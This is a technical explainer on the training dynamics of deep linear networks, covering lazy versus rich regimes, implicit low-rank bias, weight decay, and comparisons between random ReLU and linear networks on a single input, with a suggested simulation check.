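Weights are usually drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, often with variance one over the number of inputs to the layer. *From Lazy to Rich* argues that such weights approach λ-balance as the network becomes infinitely wide. This is a reasonable approximation if the inputs far outnumber the hidden units, but otherwise it can mislead. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, W_1W_1ᵀ looks like the identity, with entries near 1 on the diagonal and typically about 0.03 elsewhere, but its eigenvalues range from almost 0 to almost 4 because the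 million small entries have a large combined effect.

In *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) do not assume balanced starting weights or exactly whitened inputs. They let the width, the input dimension and the number of training examples go to infinity together, in fixed ratios. The inputs are random, the target is a noisy linear function, and the network has any number of layers and a single output. This gives equations for averages over the whole network, but no formula for each mode.

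The equations track two kinds of average. Correlation functions measure how similar a layer's signals are at two times in training. Response functions measure how much a small change to a signal at one time affects it later. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026), a review of the method, explains why these are enough by imagining one extra unit in a very large system. The unit receives a random sum of the other units' signals, which acts as noise, and the correlation function gives the statistics of that noise. The unit also disturbs the others slightly, and the response function describes how that disturbance feeds back to it. Since all the units are statistically alike, averaging over this unit's possible histories gives the same two functions, so the equations close.

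The test loss has four parts: the error of the average network, the noise in the targets, the variance due to limited width, and the variance due to limited data.

The predicted effect of width depends on how the output is scaled. The network in the 2025 paper divides its output by its width times a constant γ_0. A larger γ_0 makes the output smaller, so the weights must move further to fit the target and training is richer. If γ_0 stays fixed as the width grows (the mean-field or maximal-update parameterisation), wider networks learn faster. If γ_0 shrinks as one over the square root of the width (the neural tangent parameterisation), wider networks are lazier, meaning that their features change less, and they can learn more slowly.

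This matters for learning-rate transfer, which means tuning the step size on a small network and reusing it on a large one. The theory predicts that the best step size stays roughly constant with width if γ_0 is fixed, and increases with width under the neural tangent scaling. Bordelon and Pehlevan found both patterns in simulations of networks with widths from about a quarter of the input dimension to five times it.

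The depth experiments used residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. When that output was not scaled, the best step size changed by several orders of magnitude between one and eight hidden layers. Dividing the output by the square root of the number of hidden layers before adding it kept the best step size nearly constant, again as predicted.

The theory also predicts different results for reused and fresh data. When every step uses the same examples, a gap gradually develops between training and test loss, and if training runs too long, adding data can increase the test loss for a while. When every step uses fresh examples, the test loss falls steadily as width and batch size increase.

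For inputs whose variances follow a power law, the theory is approximate, but it starts to be accurate at widths and batch sizes of about 16. On hard tasks of this kind, it predicts that the loss falls faster in rich training than in lazy training. For example, a loss that falls as t^(−0.5) in lazy training falls as t^(−0.67) in rich training, whatever the depth. Solving the equations takes a lot of computation for long runs and very deep networks, and Bordelon and Pehlevan leave the effect of nonlinearity to future work.

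### What the first step does to the features

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, use the same random start with γ_0 fixed, but follow only one gradient step, which gives explicit formulas. They compute each layer's Gram matrix, the table of similarities between the network's representations of every pair of inputs. In a very wide network, every layer starts with the Gram matrix K of the inputs themselves. After one step of size η on m examples with targets y, hidden layer ℓ has

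K + (η² d_ℓ / m²) K y yᵀ K, with d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6

The added term has rank 1 and points towards the targets. Its coefficient d_ℓ is 1 in the first hidden layer, 5 in the second and 385 in the tenth, so deeper layers change far more. Simulations of a network with ten hidden layers matched the formula at large widths.

Better-aligned features do not always predict better. Bhandarkar and Hanin fitted the data using the Gram matrices from before and after the step, with a ridge penalty that shrinks the predictions. The new features only multiplied the old predictions by a constant of at least one, which partly undoes the shrinkage but also amplifies noise. This can reduce the test error if the inputs vary strongly along one direction and the target depends enough on that direction. If the inputs are white, meaning they vary equally in all directions, the new features cannot beat the old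 ones with a well-chosen penalty. The exact solutions for balanced weights assume white inputs, so they show how features change in a setting where the first step's features bring no such benefit.

### Telling which regime a run is in

The simplest measurement is the distance the weights move divided by their starting size. For the two-weight model, this ratio is about 0.01 when training starts from (10, 0) and 32 when it starts from (0.03, 0.03). The ratio is calculated over all the layers together because b starts at zero in the lazy run, so any movement would look enormous relative to b's own starting size.

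The neural tangent kernel gives a more direct test. In a two-layer linear network with one output, its value for inputs x and x′ is xᵀW_1ᵀW_1x′ + (W_2W_2ᵀ)(xᵀx′), so you can compute it from the weights at the start and end of training. A common way to compare two kernels is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, treating each as a list of numbers. This measure ignores overall size, and it would be zero for all four runs in the table, including the one whose kernel grew more than a thousandfold. Recording the kernel's size as well would show that growth.

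If the training loss plateaus and then falls faster, training isn't lazy. Under gradient flow with a fixed kernel, the loss is a constant plus a sum of decaying exponentials, so it can only fall more and more slowly. A curve without a plateau doesn't establish lazy training, because large balanced starting weights also give such a curve and still learn rich features.

All these measurements are worth taking at the end of training as well as early on. In the delayed rich example, the hidden unit has turned by less than one degree at t = 1, and the run looks lazy until long after the first drop in the loss.

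## Adding layers: learning speed and the preference for low rank

In a network with more than two weight matrices, each mode still starts slowly and then rises quickly, but the strong modes pull further ahead of the weak ones. The network can finish learning a strong mode while the weaker ones are still close to zero. Its map is then close to a low-rank matrix, even though the loss has no term that favours low rank.

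### The depth equation

Assume white inputs and a decoupled start, so that the modes evolve independently. Each mode now has one number per layer, a_1 to a_L, and its strength u is their product. Gradient flow on ½(s − u)² gives

τ da_i/dt = (product of the other a_j) (s − u)

As with two layers, layers that start equal stay equal. If a is their common value, then u = a^L, and the product rule gives the equation that Saxe and colleagues found for any depth:

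τ du/dt = L a^(L−1) · a^(L−1) (s − u) = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

For L = 1 this is the one-weight model, and for L = 2 it is the logistic equation. As L grows, the exponent approaches 2.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived a more general version that needs balanced weights but no alignment with the task, and that holds for any smooth loss on the product of the layers. Each singular value σ of the product follows

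τ dσ/dt = L σ^(2 − 2/L) g

where g is the rate at which the loss would fall if σ grew and its singular directions stayed fixed. For squared error, white inputs and aligned directions, g is s − σ, which gives the depth equation again. Depth enters only through the factor in front of g (for a given product matrix). With two layers, this factor is 100 times smaller at σ = 0.01 than at σ = 1. With three layers it is about 460 times smaller, and in the limit of many layers 10,000 times.

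The example with singular values 4, 2 and 1 shows the effect on timing. As before, τ = 1 and u_0 = 0.001.

| | s = 4 | s = 2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-learning time, L = 2 | 1.04 | 1.90 | 3.45 |
| Half-learning time, L = 3 | 2.37 | 4.66 | 9.14 |
| Rise from 10% to 90%, L = 2 | 0.76 to 1.31 | 1.35 to 2.45 | 2.35 to 4.55 |
| Rise from 10% to 90%, L = 3 | 2.18 to 2.49 | 4.19 to 4.99 | 7.95 to 9.96 |

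The gaps between half-learning times grow from 0.9 and 1.6 to 2.3 and 4.5, while each rise gets shorter. With two layers, the second mode starts to rise just as the first one finishes, but with three there is a long pause between them.

The early growth explains the pause. While a is small, a two-layer mode grows exponentially, but a three-layer mode follows τ da/dt = s a². Its 1/a therefore falls linearly, and the mode takes off at about τ/(s a_0), where a_0 is the starting value of a. When the mode with s = 4 takes off, the mode with s = 2 is only halfway to its own take-off. Its a has doubled, so its strength has grown about eightfold, however small it was at the start. In the example, the second mode has reached only 0.007 when the first is half learned, compared with 0.061 in the two-layer network.

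Small starting weights therefore delay learning much more in deeper networks. Reducing a_0 from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the delay with two layers, but multiplies it by 10 with three layers and by 100 with four.

### Step sizes in very deep networks

Because of the factor L in the depth equation, the learning time under gradient flow goes to zero as L goes to infinity with u_0 fixed. But real training takes finite steps, and the step size has to stay below 2/c, where c = L s^(2 − 2/L) is the largest curvature of the loss at a fully learned mode. For s = 4, this limit is 0.25 with two layers, 0.105 with three and 0.016 with ten.

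Saxe and colleagues compared depths with the step size set in proportion to one over this curvature. The number of steps then stays finite as the depth goes to infinity, which they describe as only a finite delay relative to a shallow network. The delay is proportional to s/u_0, so a very deep network needs modes that start with substantial strength to avoid a long delay. For s = 1 and u_0 = 0.001, their formulas give about 145 times as many steps to half strength in the infinitely deep network as in the two-layer one. With u_0 = 0.1, the ratio is less than five.

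They tested the prediction on MNIST with networks of fifteen depths, from 3 to 100 layers of units (2 to 99 weight matrices). Each hidden layer had 1,000 units, and training began from decoupled starts with u_0 = 0.001. For each depth they tried twenty step sizes and kept the one that reached a fixed training error in the fewest steps. Learning time levelled off as depth increased, and the best step size fell in proportion to one over the depth. Learning time here is measured in steps, and each step takes more computation in a deeper network. The levelling off depends on the starting weights. With independent Gaussian weights, scaled to preserve the size of the signal, learning time kept growing with depth.

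A step size slightly above the stable limit does not always make training diverge. In the three-layer example, a step size of 0.12 is too large for the mode with s = 4 but not for the other two. The two weaker modes settle at 2 and 1, while the strongest alternates between about 2.7 and 4.9. The loss therefore keeps oscillating, even though most of the task is learned.

Large steps also change the balance between layers. In the two-weight model, one step of size η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(s − ab)², so an oscillating error steadily shrinks the imbalance. Balanced solutions have the lowest curvature of the perfect fits. With s = 1 and a step size of 0.95, the curvature at the solution a = 1.27, b = 0.79 is too high for that solution to be stable. A run that starts near it oscillates and becomes more balanced until the curvature is low enough for the run to settle.

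### From saddle to saddle

At t = 3.5, between the first and second drops in the loss, the three-layer example has mode strengths of 4.00, 0.036 and 0.004. The map's exact rank is 3, but its effective rank (here the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values) is 1.06, rising to 2.6 by the end of training. Each drop in the loss adds one mode, so the effective rank is roughly the number of drops so far.

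This example assumes a decoupled start. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, instead studied ordinary Gaussian weights multiplied by a factor α that goes to zero while the width stays fixed. They proved that training leaves the saddle at the origin along a path where the network behaves as if every hidden layer had a single unit, then approaches a saddle where every weight matrix has rank 1. The theorem covers any differentiable convex cost on the product matrix and does not assume balanced weights, but it requires the gradient of the cost at zero to have a unique largest singular value. For more than three layers, they proved only that this behaviour occurs with probability at least one half, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck near the origin.

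Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the network then leaves the rank-1 saddle along a path that a network with two units per hidden layer could follow, approaches a rank-2 saddle, and so on until it reaches a minimum. The proof for the first move relies on the random start to avoid unfavourable directions, but nothing guarantees that training reaches the next saddle from a favourable direction. In networks with three or more layers, the loss is also shaped differently around the rank-1 saddle than around the origin, which makes the escape harder to analyse. In a simulation, they trained a network with four layers of width 100 to fill in a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3, and the loss showed the three plateaus that the conjecture predicts.

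They also worked out how small the initial weights have to be at large width. Suppose the weights in a network of width n have variance n^(−γ). When γ is below 1, a wide network starts very close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, which makes training lazy, and when γ is above 1, it starts very close to a saddle and far from any global minimum. The boundary, γ = 1, corresponds to the mean-field scaling. In simulations of four-layer networks, as width increased from 10 to 1,000, the plateaus disappeared for γ below 1, stayed about the same length at γ = 1, and grew longer for γ above 1.

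With full data and enough hidden units, the network eventually learns every mode, so the low rank along this path is temporary. The low rank can become permanent when the data leave part of the matrix undetermined. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) explains in its review of the linear case that training stops at the first of these points that fits the data. Until then, it moves from one saddle to another with a lower loss.

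### Starting weights, depth and weight decay

Researchers usually test this preference for low rank with matrix completion, the task of recovering a whole matrix from some of its entries. The product of the layers is the estimate, and the loss includes only the known entries. Many matrices fit those entries, so the rank of the final estimate depends on how the network trains.

Small starting weights are one cause of low rank. Jacot and colleagues tried to recover a 30-by-30 matrix of rank 1 from 20% of its entries, using starting weights of different sizes. With small weights, the error on the missing entries approached zero. In the lazy regime, the solutions had almost full rank and did no better than setting every missing entry to zero. This is expected, because a lazy linear network trains like a single matrix, where the missing entries receive no gradient and stay at their random starting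 values.

Depth strengthens the effect of small starting weights. Arora and colleagues trained networks to recover 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 from some of their entries, with starting weights of standard deviation 0.001. Networks with three or four layers were much more accurate than networks with two when given few entries, but all depths did well when given many. Even smaller starting weights lowered the effective rank further with two layers but made no visible difference with three or four.

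The early growth of the modes explains this difference. For example, two modes might have singular values 1 and 0.9 and both start at a strength of 0.000001. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached about 0.2 in a two-layer network, so the map is far from rank 1. In a three-layer network, the weaker mode has reached only 0.0008. A two-layer network could separate the modes just as well, but only if they started at a far smaller strength.

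Weight decay works differently, because it changes the loss itself. It adds a penalty, here ½β times the sum of all the squared weights, and so can remove weak modes even when the data determine the whole matrix. It also makes the imbalance between layers, which gradient flow would otherwise preserve, decay as e^(−2βt/τ). Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, solved this case for inputs that vary along the same axes as the task. With white inputs, each mode minimises

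½(s − a^L)² + ½Lβa²

For two layers the solution is u = s − β, or zero if β is larger than s. As β increases, the modes shrink smoothly and vanish one at a time, weakest first. In the example they vanish at β = 1, 2 and 4.

With three or more layers, the strength that minimises the loss for each mode drops abruptly to zero as β rises. For L = 3, it falls gradually to s/2 as β rises to (s/2)^(4/3), and beyond that threshold zero gives a lower loss. The thresholds in the example are 0.40, 1.00 and 2.52, and the ratios between them are larger than with two layers. A network that has already learned the mode can keep it at values of β somewhat above the threshold, because the non-zero solution remains a local minimum until its strength has fallen to s/4.

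With three or more layers, zero is also a local minimum for any positive β, because near zero the penalty is quadratic in the weights while the benefit of learning is at least cubic. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) proved this in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* for networks of any width with one output, including networks with random noise in their hidden units. They found that with two layers, zero is either the global minimum or a saddle. Kawaguchi's result that linear networks have no bad local minima therefore doesn't hold for networks with three or more layers when you add weight decay.

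Small starting weights and weight decay can therefore together remove modes that neither would remove alone. In the three-layer example, every a starts at 0.1, and a mode can grow only if s times 0.1 exceeds β. With β = 0.15, the modes with s = 4 and s = 2 grow, but the mode with s = 1 shrinks to zero, so training ends at rank 2. The global minimum contains all three modes, since 0.15 is well below the lowest threshold of 0.40. A two-layer network with the same β learns all three.

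Noise from training on small batches can carry a network out of a local minimum. Ladewig and colleagues describe such escapes as rare and cite Wang and Jacot's work on one-way jumps from high to low rank in linear networks with weight decay. This direction makes sense because a mode whose weights are all zero has zero gradients on every batch, so noise in the data cannot move those weights away from zero. A mode with non-zero weights is still affected by noise and can fall back to zero.

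To find out which cause is at work in a given run, you can change one of them at a time. If the low rank disappears when you keep training on full data, the run had simply stopped between drops. If it persists, set β to zero and continue from the same weights after adding a little noise, so that the missing modes have something to grow from. Their return points to weight decay. If they stay away, either the data do not require them or their growth is still too slow to see. (A product of many independent Gaussian matrices also has low effective rank before any training, so it is worth measuring the rank at the start too.)

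### Nuclear norm or rank

A network without weight decay can still end at a low-rank solution when many solutions fit. Researchers have tried to describe this preference as minimising some quantity. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) proposed the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. They conjectured that with small enough steps and starting weights, a two-layer factorisation with no limit on its rank converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. This would have been convenient, because minimising the nuclear norm is well understood and provably recovers low-rank matrices from enough entries. In their experiments the nuclear norm was low, though not always exactly minimal.

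They proved the conjecture for a special case, in which the matrices that describe the measurements commute. Arora and colleagues extended that proof to every depth. The extension counts against the conjecture as a general explanation, because it predicts the same solution at every depth, whereas their experiments showed that depth changes the solution. When they supplied few entries of the matrix, networks of every depth they tested found solutions with a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. With many entries, the minimum-nuclear-norm solution also has the lowest rank, so such experiments cannot distinguish a tendency towards low nuclear norm from a tendency towards low rank.

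*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives an explicit counterexample, a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix with six known entries, each equal to 1 or 100. One completion has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400, and another has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small start converges to the rank-1 matrix. Training does not go on to rank 2 because every rank-1 critical point already fits the data.

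*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives a smaller example that rules out every norm as the explanation. In a 2-by-2 matrix, the two off-diagonal entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry x is unknown. Setting x = 0 gives two singular values of 1, an effective rank of 2 and the smallest possible nuclear norm. Setting x = 10 gives singular values of about 10.1 and 0.1 and an effective rank of 1.06. Pushing the effective rank toward 1 requires x to grow without limit, which makes every norm grow too.

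The argument uses the determinant of the product matrix. Under gradient flow from balanced weights, a non-zero singular value of this matrix never reaches zero, so the determinant keeps its starting sign. Every exact solution has determinant −1. If the determinant starts positive, x times the bottom-right entry must stay larger than the product of the off-diagonal entries, which approaches 1, so x goes to infinity as the bottom-right entry shrinks towards 0. Once the loss falls to 0.00005, x is at least 98. Common random starts have a positive determinant with probability one half, whatever their scale.

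The proof assumes that the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen proved this only for two-layer networks whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity, and relied on experiments for other cases. The example also works with other numbers. If the bottom-right entry is small but not zero, the norms stay finite but can still end far above their minimum.

Razin and Cohen suggest that minimising rank may be a more useful description. It fits both counterexamples better, though in theirs every exact solution has rank 2, so only a continuous measure such as effective rank can fall. Even with such a measure, the description does not always hold. Suppose only the diagonal entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are known, both equal to 1, and every layer starts as the same small multiple of the identity. The off-diagonal entries never receive a gradient, so training ends at the identity matrix, which has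 rank 2. The all-ones matrix also fits the data and has the same nuclear norm of 2, but it has rank 1.

The theorem about the first saddle does not apply to this task, because that start is special and the task has two equally strong modes. It does not cover Razin and Cohen's example either, for the same reason. When one mode is clearly the strongest, the saddle-to-saddle account predicts a greedy search, in which the network fits the data as well as it can at rank 1 and increases the rank only if necessary. Such a search often finds a low-rank solution, but not necessarily the one with the lowest rank. Arora and colleagues concluded that a single norm may never capture the preference for low rank, and that explaining it may require following the path of training in detail.

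## Comparing random linear and nonlinear networks on one input

Random ReLU and linear networks match most closely on a single input. In that case, ReLU has the same effect as deleting a random half of a linear network's units, so you can compare the two exactly at any width. Their signal sizes follow the same kind of distribution, but the ReLU network's signals vary more from one random draw to the next, and a narrow ReLU network often outputs zero.

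At infinite width, random linear and nonlinear networks can have identical output distributions on one input. Each output is a sum of contributions from all the units in the last hidden layer, and with independent random weights this sum becomes Gaussian as the width grows. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) derive this limit for general activation functions in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*. A Gaussian centred on zero is determined by its variance, so choosing the weight variance to equalise the output variances makes the distributions identical. Any remaining difference on one input is therefore due to finite width.

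### Why ReLU acts like random deletion

For a fixed input, each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a ReLU network without biases computes

f(x) = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ... D_1 W_1 x

where each D is a mask, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. This formula holds for trained weights too, but the masks depend on the weights and the input in a complicated way.

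Random weights remove most of this complication. If the weights have a distribution symmetric around zero, reversing the signs of all the weights into a unit gives an equally likely network, in which the unit's value has the opposite sign but the same size. Each unit is therefore on with probability one half, and whether it is on is independent of the size of its value.

In *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, Hanin and Nica (2018) proved that the masks of different layers are independent, even though each layer receives the output of the one before. They give each hidden unit two fair coins, which decide whether to reverse the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights respectively. The reversals leave the distribution of the weights unchanged. For any given weights, exactly one result of the first coin switches the unit on, so the masks are independent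 fair coin flips. The remaining sign changes can be absorbed into the weights, whose distribution is symmetric.

For one input at random initialisation, the symmetry of the weights therefore provides the independence that Kawaguchi assumed for ReLU networks. Symmetry doesn't provide it after training, or for several inputs at once, since the inputs share the same weights but have different masks. In the first layer, for example, x and −x switch on opposite sets of units.

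Deleting half the units halves the average squared signal at every layer. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021) calculate in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks* that, with equal weight variances, the output variance of a ReLU network is 2^(1−L) times that of a linear network of the same shape. With 20 hidden layers, this factor is about one millionth. He initialisation, a standard choice for ReLU networks, doubles the variance of the weights that follow each ReLU from 1/n to 2/n, which preserves the average squared signal at any width. Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018) note in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* that the corresponding calculation for other activation functions requires infinite width.

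### How much one layer changes the signal

The average is the same in both networks, but a single network can be far from it. Take the squared signal to be the squared length of the vector that leaves a layer, and suppose that the weights are Gaussian and every layer has width n. Given the vector that enters, the n values that the layer computes are independent Gaussians whose variance depends only on the vector's length. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared signal by a random factor F:

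linear: F = (1/n)(z_1² + ... + z_n²)
ReLU: F = (2/n)(m_1 z_1² + ... + m_n z_n²)

Each z is a standard Gaussian, and each m is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The 2 in the second line comes from the doubled weight variance.

In the linear network, z² has mean 1 and mean square 3, so its variance is 3 − 1 = 2. F is the average of n such terms, so it has mean 1 and variance 2/n. In the ReLU network, each term is 2mz², which has mean 2 × ½ × 1 = 1 and mean square 4 × ½ × 3 = 6, so its variance is 6 − 1 = 5. F again has mean 1, but its variance is 5/n.

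Most of the extra variance comes from averaging over fewer units. A linear layer with n/2 units would have a variance of 4/n, and the remaining 1/n comes from variation in the number of active units. A ReLU network of width 100 therefore fluctuates about as much as a linear network of width 40, so the narrower linear network is the better model when the spread of the signal matters.

### The log-normal law

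After ℓ layers, the squared signal is its starting value times ℓ independent factors. Its logarithm is a sum of ℓ independent terms, so it becomes approximately Gaussian. If F has mean 1 and a small variance v, then ln F has a variance of about v and a mean of about −v/2. The logarithm of the squared signal, relative to its average, therefore has approximately

variance β and mean −β/2, with β = 2ℓ/n for linear and β = 5ℓ/n for ReLU.

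A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm is Gaussian. Hanin and Nica proved the log-normal law for a product of masked random matrices in which each unit stays on with probability p, with β = (3/p − 1)ℓ/n. Setting p = 1 gives the linear network, and p = ½ gives the ReLU network.

For 20 hidden layers of width 100, the two networks compare as follows:

| | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Log-variance β | 0.4 | 1.0 |
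| Median squared signal (mean = 1) | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Middle 95% of networks | 0.24 to 2.8 | 0.09 to 4.3 |
| Kurtosis of one output (Gaussian = 3) | 4.5 | 8.0 |

The median signal is below the mean in both types of network, because a few random draws of the weights produce very large signals that pull the mean up. The gap widens with depth. After 100 layers of width 100, the median is 0.37 of the mean in linear networks and 0.08 in ReLU networks, although the weight variance keeps the mean exactly constant from layer to layer.

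The last row of the table shows the effect on the output. For a fixed squared signal in the last hidden layer, each output is Gaussian with a variance proportional to that squared signal. The squared signal varies across random networks, so the output is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a single Gaussian. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses this mixture form to rewrite the exact density of a ReLU network's output.

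*Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) found that the kurtosis of the output, a measure of how heavy its tails are, is exactly 3(1 + 5/n)^ℓ for a ReLU network with ℓ hidden layers of width n. The same calculation for a linear network gives 3(1 + 2/n)^ℓ. For the ReLU network in the table, the exact kurtosis is 7.96, while the log-normal law predicts 8.15.

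This agreement is useful because the proven error bound is weak at ordinary sizes. For 20 layers of width 100, Hanin and Nica's general bound on the gap between the true distribution and the log-normal one is about 0.29 times an unspecified constant, and no such gap can exceed 1. Noci and colleagues also tested the law by sampling 10,000 ReLU networks of width 100 at each of several depths from 1 to 50. The outputs became less Gaussian with depth but stayed very close to the predicted mixture.

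The log-normal law is least reliable for extremely large outputs. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan show that at fixed width, the probability that an output exceeds ρ in size falls roughly as exp(−ρ^(2/L)) in both linear and ReLU networks. The log-normal tail eventually falls more slowly, so it overstates the probability of the largest outputs.

The weights don't have to be Gaussian. For other symmetric distributions with the same variance, Hanin and Nica's β gains one small term from the first layer, which depends on the fourth moment of the weights. With uniformly distributed weights, this term lowers β by at most 0.012 in the linear network of the table and 0.024 in the ReLU network, and by less if the input is spread over many coordinates. Later layers add almost no correction because each unit there sums many signals of similar size, which makes the sum nearly Gaussian.

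Since β depends on depth divided by width, you need to know both to judge whether fluctuations matter. Noci and colleagues proved that the output of a ReLU network becomes Gaussian as width and depth grow if depth grows more slowly. If they grow in proportion, the moments of the output approach those of the mixture, and if depth grows faster, the moments above the variance go to infinity. An analysis that makes the width infinite first, at fixed depth, removes these fluctuations from both networks, so it can't be used to find the difference between them.

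### Which activation functions behave alike

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* extends the comparison to other activation functions. It sets the variances of the weights and biases to critical values, at which neither the average signal nor a small difference between two inputs grows or shrinks exponentially with depth. Two activation functions belong to the same universality class if their networks, with these variances, behave alike after many layers.

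Linear and ReLU networks belong to the same class because both activation functions are scale-invariant: doubling a unit's input doubles its output. Every such function is a straight line with slope a on the positive side and a straight line with slope b on the negative side. Its critical weight variance is 2/((a² + b²)n), with no biases, and the average squared signal then stays constant at any size. The spread does depend on the slopes. Over ℓ layers, the relative variance of the squared signal grows as cℓ/n, at first order in 1/n, where

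c = 6(a⁴ + b⁴)/(a² + b²)² − 1

This gives 2 for the linear network and 5 for ReLU, matching the calculation above. The textbook calls the dependence on ℓ/n universal within the class, but calls the strength c "not universal".

The absolute value function, with a = 1 and b = −1, also has c = 2. The squared signal in an absolute value network has exactly the same distribution as in a linear network, because removing the signs of a vector's entries doesn't change its length. But the absolute value network gives the same output for x and −x, which a linear network can do only if that output is zero. We therefore learn little about how nonlinear a network is from a perfect match on one input.

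Tanh belongs to a different class because it has a built-in scale, flattening inputs above about 1. Its critical weight variance is 1/n, as in the linear network, because its slope at zero is 1. If K is the average square of a unit's value before tanh, then for small K the average square in the next layer is approximately K − 2K². So 1/K increases by about 2 per layer, and K at layer ℓ approaches 1/(2ℓ) whatever the size of the input. After 20 layers K is roughly 0.025, and a typical value is about 0.16, which tanh changes by less than one per cent.

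Each of the later layers is therefore nearly linear, but the small changes add up. At K = 0.025, a layer still reduces the average squared signal by about 5 per cent. The whole network is nearly linear only if 2Kℓ is well below 1, where K is measured at the input. For example, 20 layers reduce the squared signal by only 0.4 per cent when K = 0.0001, but by about 97 per cent when K = 1.

Tanh also damps the fluctuations. Each layer adds a relative variance of about 2/n, as in a linear network, but tanh shrinks large signals more than small ones, which removes a fraction of about 2/ℓ of the accumulated variance at layer ℓ. Together, these effects give a relative variance of (2/3)ℓ/n, the textbook's result for deep tanh networks. The same result holds for other odd functions that are close to linear near zero and flatten further out, such as sine for small inputs.

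| Activation function | Critical weight variance | Average squared signal | Relative variance, n = 100, ℓ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1/n | constant | 0.4 |
| Absolute value | 1/n | constant | 0.4 |
| Leaky ReLU (slope 0.1 below zero) | 1.98/n | constant | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 2/n | constant | 1.0 |
| Tanh | 1/n | falls as 1/(2ℓ) | 0.13 |

These are first-order values, and the tanh entry is the least accurate because its corrections grow with the logarithm of the depth. A linear network of the same width has smaller fluctuations than a ReLU network and larger fluctuations than a deep tanh network.

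Some functions fit neither class. The logistic sigmoid, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, has no critical setting, because one would require biases with a negative variance. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, has a critical setting close to ReLU's, with a weight variance of about 1.98/n and a small bias variance, but this setting holds K steady only near 3.56. K moves towards this value if it starts above it and away from it if it starts below.

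### ReLU networks that switch off

The masking argument also gives the exact distribution of the output at any width. Inactive units contribute nothing, so the network acts as a linear network made up of only the active units. In a layer of n units, the number of active units has the same distribution as the number of heads in n fair coin flips. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, and independently Noci and colleagues, proved that the output distribution of a random ReLU network on one input is a mixture of the output distributions of these narrower linear networks, plus some probability that the output is exactly zero.

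For example, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of four units, the number of active units k is one, two, three or four with probabilities 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. For each of these values, the output has the same distribution as that of a linear network with k hidden units. With probability 1/16, all four units are off and the output is zero. With a width of 100, k is nearly always between 35 and 65, so the zero case is negligible.

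In a deep network without biases, one layer with no active units is enough to make every later layer zero. Lu and colleagues give the probability that this happens on a fixed non-zero input:

P(output is zero) = 1 − (1 − 2^(−n))^ℓ

A random network of 20 ReLU layers of width 4 outputs exactly zero with probability 1 − (15/16)^20, or about 72 per cent. This probability falls quickly with width, to 1.9 per cent at width 10 and about 10^(−29) at width 100. To keep it below 1 per cent in a network of ℓ layers, the width n needs to be at least about log₂(100ℓ), which is 11 for 20 layers. A linear network with continuously distributed weights outputs exactly zero with probability zero.

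He initialisation still preserves the average squared signal in networks of width 4. Since the signal is zero in 72 per cent of them, the squared signal in the others must average about 3.6 times its starting value. The median is zero, and the log-normal law no longer applies because zero has no logarithm.

This failure can also prevent training. If a layer is zero on every input, no gradient reaches the weights at or before it, and the network can only learn a constant. Lu and colleagues trained ReLU networks with ten layers of width 2 to compute |x|, which a two-layer network can represent exactly. About 90 per cent ended up predicting the mean of the targets for every input, whichever of the common initialisations and optimisers they used. The formula gives a 92.5 per cent chance that such a network, with nine hidden layers, starts at zero on a given input, which is an upper limit on the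 chance that it starts at zero on every input.

With random biases, later layers can be active even after an earlier layer has switched off. The output therefore equals the output bias only if the last hidden layer switches off, which has probability 2^(−n) at width n, or about 6 per cent at width 4. Activity that comes only from the biases carries no information about the input, so a non-zero output doesn't prove that the input affected it.

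### A check to run

You can test these predictions with a short program and no training data.

1. Choose one input with 100 coordinates and scale it to length 1. Draw 10,000 linear networks and 10,000 ReLU networks, each with 20 layers of width 100 and no biases. Use Gaussian weights with variance 1/100 for the linear networks and 2/100 for the ReLU networks, and apply ReLU after every layer, including the last.
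2. Record the squared length of the vector after each layer. Its mean should stay near 1 in both sets, with medians at layer 20 of about 0.82 and 0.61.
3. Plot the variance of the logarithm against depth. Both plots should be nearly straight lines, with slopes of about 0.02 and 0.05. At layer 20, expect about 0.40 for linear and 1.04 for ReLU. The excess over 1.0 comes from terms of order 1/n² that the law leaves out.
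4. Plot a histogram of the logarithms at layer 20 and draw the predicted Gaussian, with mean −β/2 and variance β, over it. Compare the distributions only, because a ReLU network and a linear network with the same weights will generally have different signals.
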